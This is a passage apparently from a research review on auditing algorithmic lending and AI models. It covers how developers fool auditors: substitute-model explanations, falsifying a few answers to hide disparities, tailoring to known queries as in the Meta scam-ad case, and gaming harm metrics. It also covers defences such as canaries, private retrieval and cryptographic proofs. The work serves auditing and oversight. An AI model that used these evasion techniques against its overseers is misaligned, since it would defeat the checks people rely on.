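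Checking an anchor is easier but still takes more queries than testing the model without it. To estimate how often the rule holds to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 740 cases from the anchor's region. Narrowing the margin to 1 point raises this to about 18,400, because the number of cases grows with the square of the precision. The auditor can detect a feature that changes 5% of decisions with only about 60 random pairs and no explanations, or one that changes 1% with about 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor that expects lies to use random testing.

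### One applicant, one false reason

A single refused applicant has much less evidence than an auditor. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the applicant to someone whom a nightclub bouncer turns away because of their skin colour. The bouncer blames the person's white shoes. The shoes are white and the club has refused entry, so nothing the person can see contradicts the stated reason.

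A company can automate the same lie. For each applicant, it explains a substitute model that ignores the forbidden features but makes the same decision as the real one. These substitutes are much like the local models that Aïvodji and colleagues found for rejected women. They are easy to find, since half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore those features agree with any given decision. If the real model is a decision tree, the company can delete every question about a forbidden feature such as age and join the branches that the applicant would have followed. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no one can detect the substitution from a single explanation.

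A bouncer who blames a refusal on white shoes is exposed if another guest gets in wearing them. The equivalent in lending is a pair of applicants who match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how common such pairs are for 30 neural networks trained on the German Credit data. They swapped four sensitive features (employment, sex/marital status, age, and foreign nationality) between real profiles. Swapping sex/marital status alone changed 0.27% of decisions, and swapping all four changed 4.25%.

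They calculate that an auditor would need 2,555 pairs in the first case and 160 in the second for 99% confidence, but these figures match 99.9% confidence, and 99% would take about 1,700 and 106. They present the numbers as evidence that detection is hard, which is fair for a customer using a website that may block repeated queries. For a regulator with legal access to the model, a few thousand automated queries are a small burden. The search for such pairs also doesn't use the explanations.

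### Testing the decisions instead

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner needs to query the model even to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. They conclude that once the examiner can query the model, the explanations are redundant, and the examiner should test the model's decisions for discrimination on data the examiner chooses.

For the demographic parity gap, this is clearly right. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants at random from the lender's records and finds approval rates of 60% and 40%. The estimated 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, whether the model uses 10 features or 10,000. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory behind this. The number of cases needed to estimate an average decision over a whole population depends on the desired accuracy, not on the model's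 complexity.

Their theory also shows when auditors can't avoid the difficulty of checking explanations by testing decisions directly. They study the average decision in each of many neighbourhoods, and the amount of data needed can grow with the number of separate neighbourhoods. The difficulty that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found with anchors is a special case of this, and it comes from asking about small groups. Direct testing needs little data when the question is broad, but an auditor that wants the approval rate for Black women over 60 in every district will run short of cases even if it ignores explanations.

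Rare effects also take many queries to find. If sex changes one decision in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of seeing such a change. A refused applicant also cannot learn from an approval gap, however precise, why the lender refused that particular application. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that more research is needed to establish which legally relevant properties an examiner can assess by querying. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the auditor needs fuller access to the model. Direct testing may also require that access if the lender can alter the model's answers.

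So explanations are still useful to an auditor, but only for deciding what to test. If a SHAP chart attributes a lot of weight to postcode, the auditor can compare approval rates by postcode, and if the chart is misleading, the auditor has only wasted some queries. But an auditor who skips the tests because a chart shows nothing suspicious could miss a real problem.

An explanation can also commit the lender to a claim that the auditor can test. Suppose the lender states that its model refuses at least 95% of applicants who earn under $30,000 and owe more than 40% of their income. The auditor takes a random sample of 100 such applicants and finds 15 approvals. If the claim were true, fewer than one in a thousand samples would contain 15 or more approvals. A SHAP chart can't be tested this way because it makes no claim about other applicants. A lender that expects the test will prefer claims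 that cover few other people, so the auditor should set a minimum share of applicants that each claim must cover.

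## Which explanation should an auditor demand?

A regulator who can require testable claims from lenders must also decide what those claims should cover. A credit model may use hundreds of features, and no examiner could follow a description of them all. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out which few features a regulator should ask about, and whether it would do better to ban complicated models altogether.

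### How a short summary divides control

Their model is a *delegation game*, in which one party lets another make a choice but limits the options. The regulator first announces which summaries of a credit model it will accept. The lender then trains on its data and may deploy any model, however complex, that has an acceptable summary.

The summary is a linear regression. The lender finds the weighted sum of a few named features that comes closest to its model's scores for all applicants. This is similar to a LIME explanation, but it covers all applicants instead of one applicant's neighbourhood. The regulator can see and dictate the weights, but sees nothing else of the model. The lender cares only about accurate predictions, measured by average squared error. The regulator values accuracy but also has another goal, such as a smaller gap between groups.

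Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, that are independent of each other. Half of all applicants have x₁, and a smaller share q have x₂. Any model that uses only these features has the form

f = θ₀ + θ₁(x₁ − ½) + θ₂(x₂ − q) + θ₁₂(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − q).

If the summary covers only x₁, the regression returns θ₀ and θ₁, because the other two terms average out to zero. The regulator can therefore set θ₀ and θ₁, while the lender keeps its preferred θ₂ and θ₁₂. Blattner and colleagues prove that the same result holds for any number of features. The lender's final model is the summary the regulator requires plus the remainder the lender would have chosen without regulation.

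In a hypothetical example, x₁ is a past default and x₂ is a thin credit file, meaning a short borrowing history. Thin files belong to 30% of applicants. The lender's preferred model predicts repayment with θ₀ = 0.80, θ₁ = −0.20, θ₂ = −0.10 and θ₁₂ = −0.05. A quarter of applicants belong to a minority group, and 60% of them have thin files, compared with 20% of other applicants. Past defaults are equally common in both groups and unrelated to thin files. The gap in average scores is then 0.10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

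A regulator who sees the weight on thin files can set it to zero, which removes the 4-point gap and still lets the lender use past defaults. If the regulator sees only the weight on past defaults, no change to that weight will affect the gap.

### General and targeted explainers

In this example, the summary that tells the regulator most about the scores is the wrong one to ask for.

| Feature in the summary | Variation in scores it explains | Gap the regulator can remove |
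|---|---|---|
| Past default | 82% | none |
| Thin file | 17% | all 4 points |

Blattner and colleagues use the term "agnostic explainer" for a summary that captures as much as possible of a model's average behaviour. It is a *general explainer*, designed without any particular concern in mind. They note that many existing tools have this aim, but prove that such an explainer is generally inefficient for regulation. A *targeted explainer* does better because it covers the features on which the two sides disagree.

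Let f_L be the model the lender would most like to use and f_R the one the regulator would most like it to use. The best set of features is the one whose weighted sum s(x) makes

E[(f_L(x) − f_R(x) − s(x))²]

as small as possible. The regulator should look for features that predict the difference between the two ideal models. Features that matter a great deal to the score, but that both sides would use in the same way, can stay out of the summary.

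If the two sides disagree only about a gap between groups, the best features are those that best predict group membership. A regulator who can observe membership itself should ask for the average score in each group and nothing else about the model. Blattner and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and others. An auditor testing decisions directly would make the same kind of group comparison, so it is hardly an explanation of the model. Targeted explainers are most useful when the lender's records omit race but include features correlated with it.

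An auditor with a different concern should ask about different features. In another of their examples, a home-equity line of credit is a sign of a reliable borrower in good times and of a risky one in a downturn. A regulator worried about bank losses in a recession should ask how the model treats these credit lines, even if past defaults affect the average score more.

Targeting also makes it harder for the lender to pick a flattering explanation. Once the regulator has named the population and a set of features that don't duplicate one another, the regression has only one correct answer, so the lender cannot rerun it with other settings until the weights look better.

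### What happened on real credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to train a model that predicts default within two years, and the rest to test it. The model had 518 variables and used boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model did not use race or ethnicity, but the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses to choose the targeted features and measure the gaps.

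They then acted as both lender and regulator. Each explainer covered five variables, and the lender had to match the weights the regulator wanted on those five. The simple model used for comparison was a linear regression on only five variables. The approval gaps below assume that the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Squared error |
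|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, regulator's choice | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |

The targeted explainer removed almost all of the approval gap, and the lender's predictions were still more accurate than either simple model's. According to the paper's introduction, a simple model reduces the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but the detailed results show a larger effect. The gap fell by 2.7 points, to 1.8, when the lender chose the simple model, and to 1.0 when the regulator chose it.

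The approval gap makes the targeted explainer look somewhat better than it is. The groups' average scores still differed by 4.0 points, so a lender that used a different cut-off, or set interest rates from the scores, might treat the groups differently. The regulator's simple model was slightly fairer by this measure, with a gap of 3.5 points. The complex model's advantage over it was mostly in accuracy.

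Most of the benefit came from having any explainer at all. The general explainer achieved roughly 58% of the improvement that complete control of the model would bring, and the targeted explainer achieved roughly 66%. These figures are estimated from the trade-off between accuracy and the score gap that the results imply for the regulator in the study.

The two explainers selected different kinds of variable. Only the general explainer used variables such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent and the number that had been at least 60 days overdue. The targeted explainer instead used the average credit limit on the person's cards and whether the person had recently been a "transactor", someone who pays off the card balance instead of carrying debt. Blattner and colleagues suggest that these variables reflect access to credit, which historical exclusion may have shaped.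 Two of the five targeted variables seem to be near-duplicates, since both record that information about a recent premium card is missing and have the same correlation with minority status. The regulator may therefore have achieved this result with only four distinct facts about each borrower.

In a second exercise, the regulator worried instead that the model would predict badly in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently refused, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and repay otherwise. The model's squared error in the recession fell from 0.178 without restrictions to 0.156 with either explainer. Targeting made little difference because the variables that predict default in general are similar to those that identify people at risk in a recession. Targeting therefore seems most useful when the regulator's concern has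 little to do with what the model mainly predicts, as with racial gaps.

The results were similar with ten or twenty variables instead of five. The study has not appeared in a journal, according to RePEc's *Jann Spiess* page, which dates the latest revision to May 2024. The researchers also used their own models, so the 4.5-point gap doesn't describe any real lender.

### Should regulators require simple models instead?

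In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. People can read an interpretable model directly, as they would a short list of rules or a points table. A lender that uses one has no separate explanation to distort, because the model is the explanation. The lender also can't choose which reasons to give, which answers Bordt and colleagues' objection to post-hoc explanations.

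The usual objection is that simple models predict less well, so lenders refuse people who would have repaid and lend to people who don't. Rudin disputes that this cost is generally large for data with meaningful features. Blattner and colleagues treat it as a trade-off and derive the conditions under which each policy is better for the regulator. A complex model with an explainer wins if and only if

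min E[(f_L − f_R − s₂(x))²] < min E[(f_R − s₁(x))²],

where s₂ is a weighted sum of the features in the explainer and s₁ is a weighted sum of those in the simple model. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has used the explainer. The right side is the loss from replacing the regulator's ideal model with a simple one. Simplicity is therefore better if the two sides disagree a lot in ways that the explainer does not cover, or if a simple rule comes close to what the regulator wants anyway.

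Both conditions can arise in the thin-file example. Suppose the regulator's ideal is the lender's model with the weight on thin files set to zero. A simple model based only on past defaults then has a loss of about 0.0001, because it lacks only the small interaction term. A complex model has a loss of 0.0021 with the general explainer, because the lender keeps its penalty for thin files, and a loss of zero with the targeted explainer. A regulator who could obtain only the general explainer should therefore ban the complex model. But if the interaction were −0.30 instead of −0.05, the simple model's loss would rise to 0.0047, and the regulator would be better off allowing the complex model even with the general explainer.

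Requiring a simple model can create a conflict between vendor and buyer that wasn't there before. A hospital might buy a screening tool from a vendor whose own patients are older or sicker. If both agree on how likely a patient with a given record is to have the disease, a flexible model can be right for every kind of patient, and both will want the same one. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of patient, and the vendor will choose the compromise that suits its own patients. This assumes the vendor has enough data to learn the right answers for the hospital's patients too.

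The credit study's results favour complex models, but the simple models it compared them with were weak. A linear regression on all 518 variables had a squared error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. The five-variable version had an error of 0.1103, so most of the loss in accuracy came from discarding variables rather than from giving up trees. A standard regression on a commercial credit score alone also did better than the five variables, with an error of 0.1031. An examiner couldn't take in 518 weights at a glance, but could use a computer to calculate exactly how such a model treats any applicant. The study shows that a limit of five variables is too strict for this data, but not that a regulator must choose between accuracy and a model it can inspect in full.

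Blattner and colleagues also say that lenders and regulators both prefer complex models with an explainer. That holds in the fairness exercise. In the recession exercise, the lender, which gives normal times 80% weight and a downturn 20%, has a combined error of 0.131 under the targeted explainer. Its error would be higher with the simple model the regulator would choose (0.142), but lower with a simple model of its own choosing (0.123). A lender might therefore prefer a ban on complex models to a complex model whose most important weights the regulator dictates.

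### What the theory takes for granted

The theory's main limit is that its regulator always receives a true summary of the deployed model. A lender that ran the regression on a cleaner model than the one it deploys would defeat a targeted explainer as easily as a general one. Using real applicants would at least remove the artificial inputs that Slack and colleagues exploited, and an auditor with the scores and the five variables could run the regression itself. The auditor would still need proof that the scores came from the model that decides real applications, which the next section covers. The theory also leaves out an advantage of simple models. If the lender has declared a short rule, both the auditor and the applicant can check any past decision against it with a calculator. The case for simple models is therefore stronger when lenders are more likely to falsify their summaries.

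The lender in the model is also fairly benign. It wants accurate predictions and accepts a racial gap only as a side effect, so it doesn't try to restore the gap once the regulator has fixed five weights. A lender that profited from the gap could restore it by changing how it uses the other 513 variables. It would have plenty of room to do this, because each targeted variable in the study accounts for only about 3% or 4% of the variation in minority status. An auditor who suspects this should measure the gap directly, on a sample of applicants whose race it knows.

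To decide what weight the lender should put on thin files, the regulator needs an idea of what its own ideal model would look like. The researchers could work this out because they had the lender's training data, but a real agency would need similar data of its own or a requirement that lenders share theirs. Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator with only rough beliefs about the data can still choose which features to ask about, though setting the right weights is harder.

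Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules that apply before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. They see the middle stage as an opportunity particular to algorithms, because earlier rules are rigid and later ones are blunt. A targeted explainer suits that stage well because the auditor can examine how the trained model would treat applicants before it has refused anyone.

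### When the explanation goes to customers

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models competition between two firms and seems to offer a reason not to demand full explanations. The firms sell a product that depends on AI, such as a loan. They first choose how to explain the AI's decisions, then the product's quality, and finally its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in what kind of explanation they prefer. Explanations cost the firms nothing.

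The policymaker sets a level of explanation, from none to full, and either requires both firms to provide it or lets each decide whether to offer it. Mohammadi and colleagues find that a mandate often makes society better off, but that full explanation can leave both firms and customers worse off than partial explanation. Making explanations optional sometimes works just as well as a mandate. The firms can then offer different explanations, which helps them avoid a price war and gives customers with different tastes more choice. Explanations can also raise prices, because customers will pay more for a product they value more.

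The 2022 preprint measures policies by total welfare, including the firms' profits, and finds that an unregulated market can do as well as a regulated one. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the version published in *Marketing Science*, uses only the benefit to consumers and finds that flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. This is a weaker case against regulation than the preprint's.

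Neither version covers audits in much detail. Customers in the model value an explanation as part of the product, whereas an auditor wants it as evidence. No firm in the preprint's model gives a false explanation, and the harm comes through prices, quality and choice. That harm shouldn't arise from a report that only an examiner sees, and the same applies to Hotz and Xiao's model of competing firms.

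The preprint also leaves out the possibility that people use explanations to game or attack the model. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) proposes addressing that risk by giving only regulators, auditors and qualified researchers access to the details, under controlled conditions. Researchers already use sensitive US census records in a similar way, working in secure data centres without releasing the records. An auditor could then demand a targeted summary, or the full model, even where customers are better off with a partial explanation.

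## How can an audit stop a developer from tailoring its answers?

A regulator can ask for the right summary and still learn little if the developer anticipates the questions. Meta prepared for regulators' questions in Japan, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in December 2025. The article is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page.

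In 2024, Meta feared that Japan, whose regulators were upset about scam ads on its platforms, would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff knew that the regulators judged its progress by searching the Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads in the library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

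Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions did protect some people, but after Meta had cleaned up the most popular searches, regulators could no longer use those results to judge how common scams were among all the other ads. Meta's staff wrote that they wanted problem ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

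Meta did not have to give anyone a false answer. A lender could copy Meta by treating people fairly only when it expects the auditor to check their cases. It could also leave its model unchanged and lie about those cases, which is cheaper and may take very few lies.

### How few false answers it takes

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few. Suppose the auditor sends the lender a list of applicants, collects the model's decisions and computes the demographic parity gap d. The lender fails if d is above a tolerance ε. One false answer changes one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so lies about the smaller group have the most effect. If the smaller group has n_min members, the lender has to falsify at least

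(d − ε) · n_min

answers, rounded up. In an audit of 400 applicants, 200 from each group, it takes only two false answers to hide a disparity of 0.01, or 1 percentage point above the tolerance.

The lender in the running example has a gap of 20 points. If the tolerance is 5 points and the audit includes 200 Black applicants, the lender has to falsify 30 answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants are Black, it has to falsify just 6.

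The auditor can catch some of these lies with *canaries*, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. For example, it could draw all 400 applicants from people who have already had a decision from the lender, and privately collect the decision letters of 20 of them. If the lender falsifies m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one lie is

P = 1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k,

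where q is the probability that the lender cannot tell a canary from an ordinary query. With 20 canaries that the lender never recognises (q = 1), the formula gives these results:

| False answers out of 400 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 26% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 40 | 88% |

The lender with the 20-point gap therefore runs a 79% risk of being caught in the balanced audit, but only a 26% risk in the one with 40 Black applicants. More canaries help, but a few false answers remain hard to catch. To have a 95% chance of catching a lender who gives two, the auditor would already need to know about 310 of the 400 true answers. Whether a 9.5% risk is enough to deter a lender depends on the fine, which the next section covers.

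An auditor may also know roughly what the answers should look like without being certain of any of them. According to Godinot and colleagues, *Robust ML Auditing Using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) showed that an auditor with prior knowledge of the ground truth can detect manipulation, as long as the developer doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. In lending, this knowledge might be a private record of which past borrowers repaid. If the lender falsely claims to approve many people who went on to default, its answers will fit the record worse than an accurate model's would. But two false answers about borderline applicants would probably go unnoticed, and the record is of little use once the lender has a copy.

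### Hiding the questions in a larger pool

Godinot and colleagues propose that the auditor keep its choice of applicants secret. Their protocol, R²esPIR, works as follows:

1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large pool of applicants, such as 2,000.
2. The lender runs its model on the whole pool and sends the auditor a short code computed from all the answers. The code doesn't reveal the answers, but the auditor can use it to detect any later change to them.
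3. The auditor picks 400 applicants at random and retrieves the answers for those 400 only. The lender does not learn which ones it picked.
4. The auditor computes the gap and compares it with the tolerance.

The third step uses a cryptographic method called *private information retrieval*. To fetch one answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The lender multiplies its table of answers by the still-encrypted list and returns a result that only the auditor can read. The auditor sees no more of the model's answers than it would in an ordinary audit, which matters to a lender that treats its model as a trade secret.

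A dishonest lender now has to falsify answers throughout the pool. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample can show a bigger gap than the pool does. Godinot and colleagues prove that the lender passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the pool. They describe this as a lower bound on the lender's effort, but the theorem shows only that this many false answers is enough, not that fewer would fail.

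With a pool of 2,000 and a sample of 400, both evenly split between the groups, a lender that wants a 95% chance of passing needs a margin of 21 points under the formula. Hiding a disparity of 1 point would then take 220 false answers instead of two. The lender cannot achieve that margin if the tolerance is below 21 points, but it doesn't need one that large. When approval rates are near one-half, ordinary sampling error implies that a margin of about 7 points is enough, which takes roughly 80 false answers, or 4% of the pool. Twenty canaries would expose the lender 56% of the time, still far better than 9.5%.

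A lender willing to risk failing the audit needs far fewer false answers. With 10, it can bring the pool's gap down to exactly the tolerance and pass about half the time. Ten answers out of 2,000 is the same proportion as two out of 400, so the canaries are no more likely to expose the lender than before. The protocol therefore raises the risk of detection mainly for lenders that want to be sure of passing.

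To see how the protocol would perform on real data, Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets and measured the models' gaps. They then calculated how many answers a developer would have to falsify to hide half of each gap. The table shows four of their seven settings, with 20 canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
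|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 37% | 60% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 21% | 37% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 9% | 17% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Detection nearly doubles, largely because the figures assume that the developer erases the whole gap from the pool, compared with half of it in the ordinary audit. They assume this because the tolerance in all seven settings is too small for the margin in the theorem. They also assume that the developer wants an 80% chance of passing. For COMPAS and race, a rough calculation from sampling error suggests that about 94 false answers would achieve this, not 156. The canaries would then catch the developer 42% of the time, only slightly more often than in the ordinary audit.

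Another cause of the low detection rates for hate speech is that the smaller group makes up only 8% of that pool, so a few false answers can have a large effect. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately to avoid this imbalance.

The cryptography takes little computing time. A table of 128 KiB can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and retrieving one item from a table of that size took about a millisecond, compared with 3.6 seconds for an 8 GiB table. Agreeing on a pool that represents the lender's real applicants is harder. Since the lender knows who is in the pool, it can still treat them better than everyone else. Running the model on encrypted applications would remove the need for a shared pool, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow for now.

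### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Hidden questions and canaries protect the auditor's record of decisions but not the explanations that come with them. A lender could report every decision truthfully but compute its LIME explanations on a different, cleaner model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that prevents this switch without revealing the model.

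The system combines two cryptographic tools. A *cryptographic commitment* is a published code that ties the lender to one exact set of model weights but doesn't disclose them. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that the lender did a calculation correctly on secret data, and reveals nothing else about the data. For a loan applicant, the process would be:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights and fixes the LIME settings. It also commits to a secret random number.
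2. The applicant submits an application along with a random number of their own.
3. The lender generates LIME's altered copies from the two numbers combined, so neither side can choose which copies LIME uses.
4. The lender runs the model on the application and completes the LIME explanation.
5. The lender sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation with the committed weights and settings.
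6. The applicant's software checks the proof.

Combining the random numbers stops the lender from rerunning LIME privately until it gets an explanation it likes. The proof also means applicants don't have to pool their letters and check them for consistency.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets, including German Credit, with neural networks of only a few hundred weights and 300 altered copies per explanation. A proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. For a variant of LIME that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision, generating the proof took 4.85 minutes. A lender that takes a day to answer an application could accept either delay. But the tests with decision trees used only five or six trees per model, and commercial credit models can be much larger.

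For large language models, the latest figures are for proving a model's output, not an explanation of that output. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the calculations of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds. At that rate, proving the 300 model runs behind one LIME explanation of a text this long would take almost eight hours and cost about $19. An examiner could afford that for a few dozen cases, but a company could not do it for every answer.

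Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, which chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company would have to serve that version for the proofs to cover the answers its users get. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, though by default each proof checks only one token.

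*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also offers a much faster method. The developer commits to the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The drawback is that the proof is larger, about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB, and includes some of the model's weights.

### What a valid proof does not establish

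A valid ExpProof certificate establishes that the explanation is the one LIME gives for the committed model, but not that it is informative or even true. If the lender commits to a model like those of Slack and colleagues, which treat altered copies differently from real files, LIME will produce an innocent-looking explanation and the proof will still be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a developer from training a model to produce innocuous explanations. They suggest that a proof of how the developer trained the model could help.

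Such proofs are becoming practical for larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) adds up benchmarks of separate operations to estimate that a 512-token check on a model with 13 billion parameters would take 131 seconds to prove, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. But a proof of training shows only that the developer followed a stated recipe, so the auditor would still have to read the recipe and notice anything in it that rewards innocent-looking explanations.

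A proof given to an auditor also doesn't establish that the same model decides real applications. The lender could keep the committed model for audits and use another for real applicants. To rule this out, the lender would have to attach a proof to every decision letter, and the regulator would have to hold the official copy of the commitment so that the lender couldn't show different commitments to different people. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) provides a proof for each language model response, which checks the response against weights fixed when the company published the model. Even with a proof for every decision, a loan officer could overrule the model or enter the wrong income, and the proof would still be valid.

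### Trusted hardware and direct access

Special hardware can also tie an answer to a model. Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program and signs a statement of which program it ran. This avoids the computation needed to prove every calculation, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and Godinot and colleagues add that the need for particular hardware limits where regulators can use it. Like a cryptographic proof, the signature doesn't show whether the program's explanations are informative or whether real applicants get their decisions from it.

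A regulator with legal powers may not need any of this, because it can demand the model itself. Casper and colleagues summed up the case for doing so in the title of their 2024 paper, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. The possible levels of access differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- With *query access*, the auditor sends cases and the lender returns answers, which the lender can falsify.
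- With *access to the weights*, the auditor runs the model itself, on any cases and with any explainer. The lender no longer handles the answers, but it could still hand over the wrong model.
- With *access to data and records*, the auditor can also examine the training data and compare the model with the lender's past decisions.

Having the weights can also make explanations more precise. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives an algorithm for computing a neural network's exact SHAP values, or provable bounds on them. A lender cannot exploit sampling error when the values are exact, but SHAP's other limits remain.

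To help check whether the lender has handed over the right model, the auditor can run it on a random sample of past applications and compare its decisions with the recorded ones. As in the earlier test with random pairs, about 60 cases are usually enough to reveal a model that decides 5% of cases differently. The lender could alter its records to match the model, so the auditor should confirm some of them with the applicants.

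Developers resist this much access. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes auditors' access as negotiated, with the developer's trade secrets and the privacy of people in the data as reasons to limit it.

### When only the measured part improves

An auditor who has the right model and true answers can still face the problem the Japanese regulators had. The developer may really improve whatever the auditor measures but do nothing about the rest of the harm.

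Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study this kind of tailoring on platforms that recommend content. Suppose a regulator uses an automated classifier to score each recommended item for harm, and sets a limit on the average score. The same harmful message can appear with different wording, captions or thumbnails, and the classifier may score these versions differently. In one constructed example, a harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 in an altered one. If the limit is 0.15, the platform can pass by recommending only the altered version, even though every recommendation is harmful.

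The proposed remedy is for the auditor to group versions that have the same meaning and give each one the group's highest score, so the platform gains nothing by switching between them. In the example, when the platform then meets the 0.15 limit in the most profitable way, only 1.2% of its recommendations are harmful.

The new score also gives the auditor a guarantee. Let M be the average score after grouping, and let α be the lowest group score among the harmful groups. Then

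share of harmful recommendations ≤ M/α,

whatever the platform does. In the example α is 0.85, so a limit of 0.20 guarantees that no more than 23.5% of recommendations are harmful.

The guarantee depends on the auditor's groups and classifier. If the classifier gives every version of some harmful message a score of 0.05 or less, a limit of 0.20 guarantees nothing. If the auditor mislabels even one harmful item as harmless, the platform can recommend that item to everybody. Burnat and Davidson warn auditors not to rely on average labelling accuracy, because the platform can concentrate on the few errors. They have tested the method only on invented catalogues of content.

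If an auditor checks only how much weight a lender puts on postcode, a lender under pressure to reduce that weight could shift it to the applicant's nearest branch. The retrained model in an earlier experiment made a similar switch from sex to marital status. An auditor would do better to treat postcode and its close substitutes as one feature.

Privacy protection can have a similar effect, because it makes some harms easier to see than others. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's record from them. The auditor has a limited *privacy budget*, and giving a statistic more of it makes that statistic more accurate. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, the auditor divides this budget and its follow-up staff among several measures of harm. The developer sees this division before deciding which harms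 to reduce.

Let η_j be the visibility of harm j, which rises with both its follow-up staff and its privacy budget. Let g_j(m_j) be the amount of that harm left after the developer puts in effort m_j. The developer minimises

Σ η_j · g_j(m_j) + the cost of its effort,

so it works hardest on the most visible harms. In one example there are three harms of equal size, but the regulator considers the first three times as important as each of the others. The table shows how much of each harm remains if all three start at 1.

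| Auditor's attention | First harm | Second harm | Third harm | Total weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 4.19 |
| Mostly on the first harm | 0.687 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 3.97 |

Concentrating on the first harm lowers the weighted total by about 5%. But the unweighted total rises from 2.51 to 2.59, and people affected by the other two harms are worse off. Whether the regulator should accept this depends on how sure it is of its weights.

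Burnat and Davidson prove that the developer's response can also defeat the regulator's aims. They consider a symmetric case with two harms and a fixed total effort. If the less visible harm matters enough to the regulator, a developer that puts more effort into reducing the more visible one leaves the regulator worse off than a developer that divides its effort equally. They measure how well off the regulator is by the harm that remains, giving more weight to harms that are important or hard to see. In other cases, the response can leave the regulator better or worse off.

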